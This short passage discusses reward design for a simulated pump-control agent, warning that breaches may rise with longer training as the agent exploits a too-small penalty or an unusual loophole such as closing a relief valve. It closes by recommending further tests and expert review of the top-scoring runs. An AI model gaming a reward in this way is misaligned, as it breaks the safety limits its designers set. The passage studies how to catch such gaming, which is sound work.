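If breaches under the corrected reward had instead risen from 4% to 60% with longer training, the reward would have reflected something about pressure from the labels but failed to prevent breaches as the agent optimised it further. The penalty might be too small, or the agent might have found an unusual breach such as the closed relief valve. Short tests can miss this, and even the repaired insulin reward produced worse results with longer training.

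The engineers should repeat the test with the simulated pump on rubber mounts, in case the reward penalises vibration instead of pressure. They should also show experts the highest-scoring runs from each stage of training, because these may break limits that the gauges do not record.
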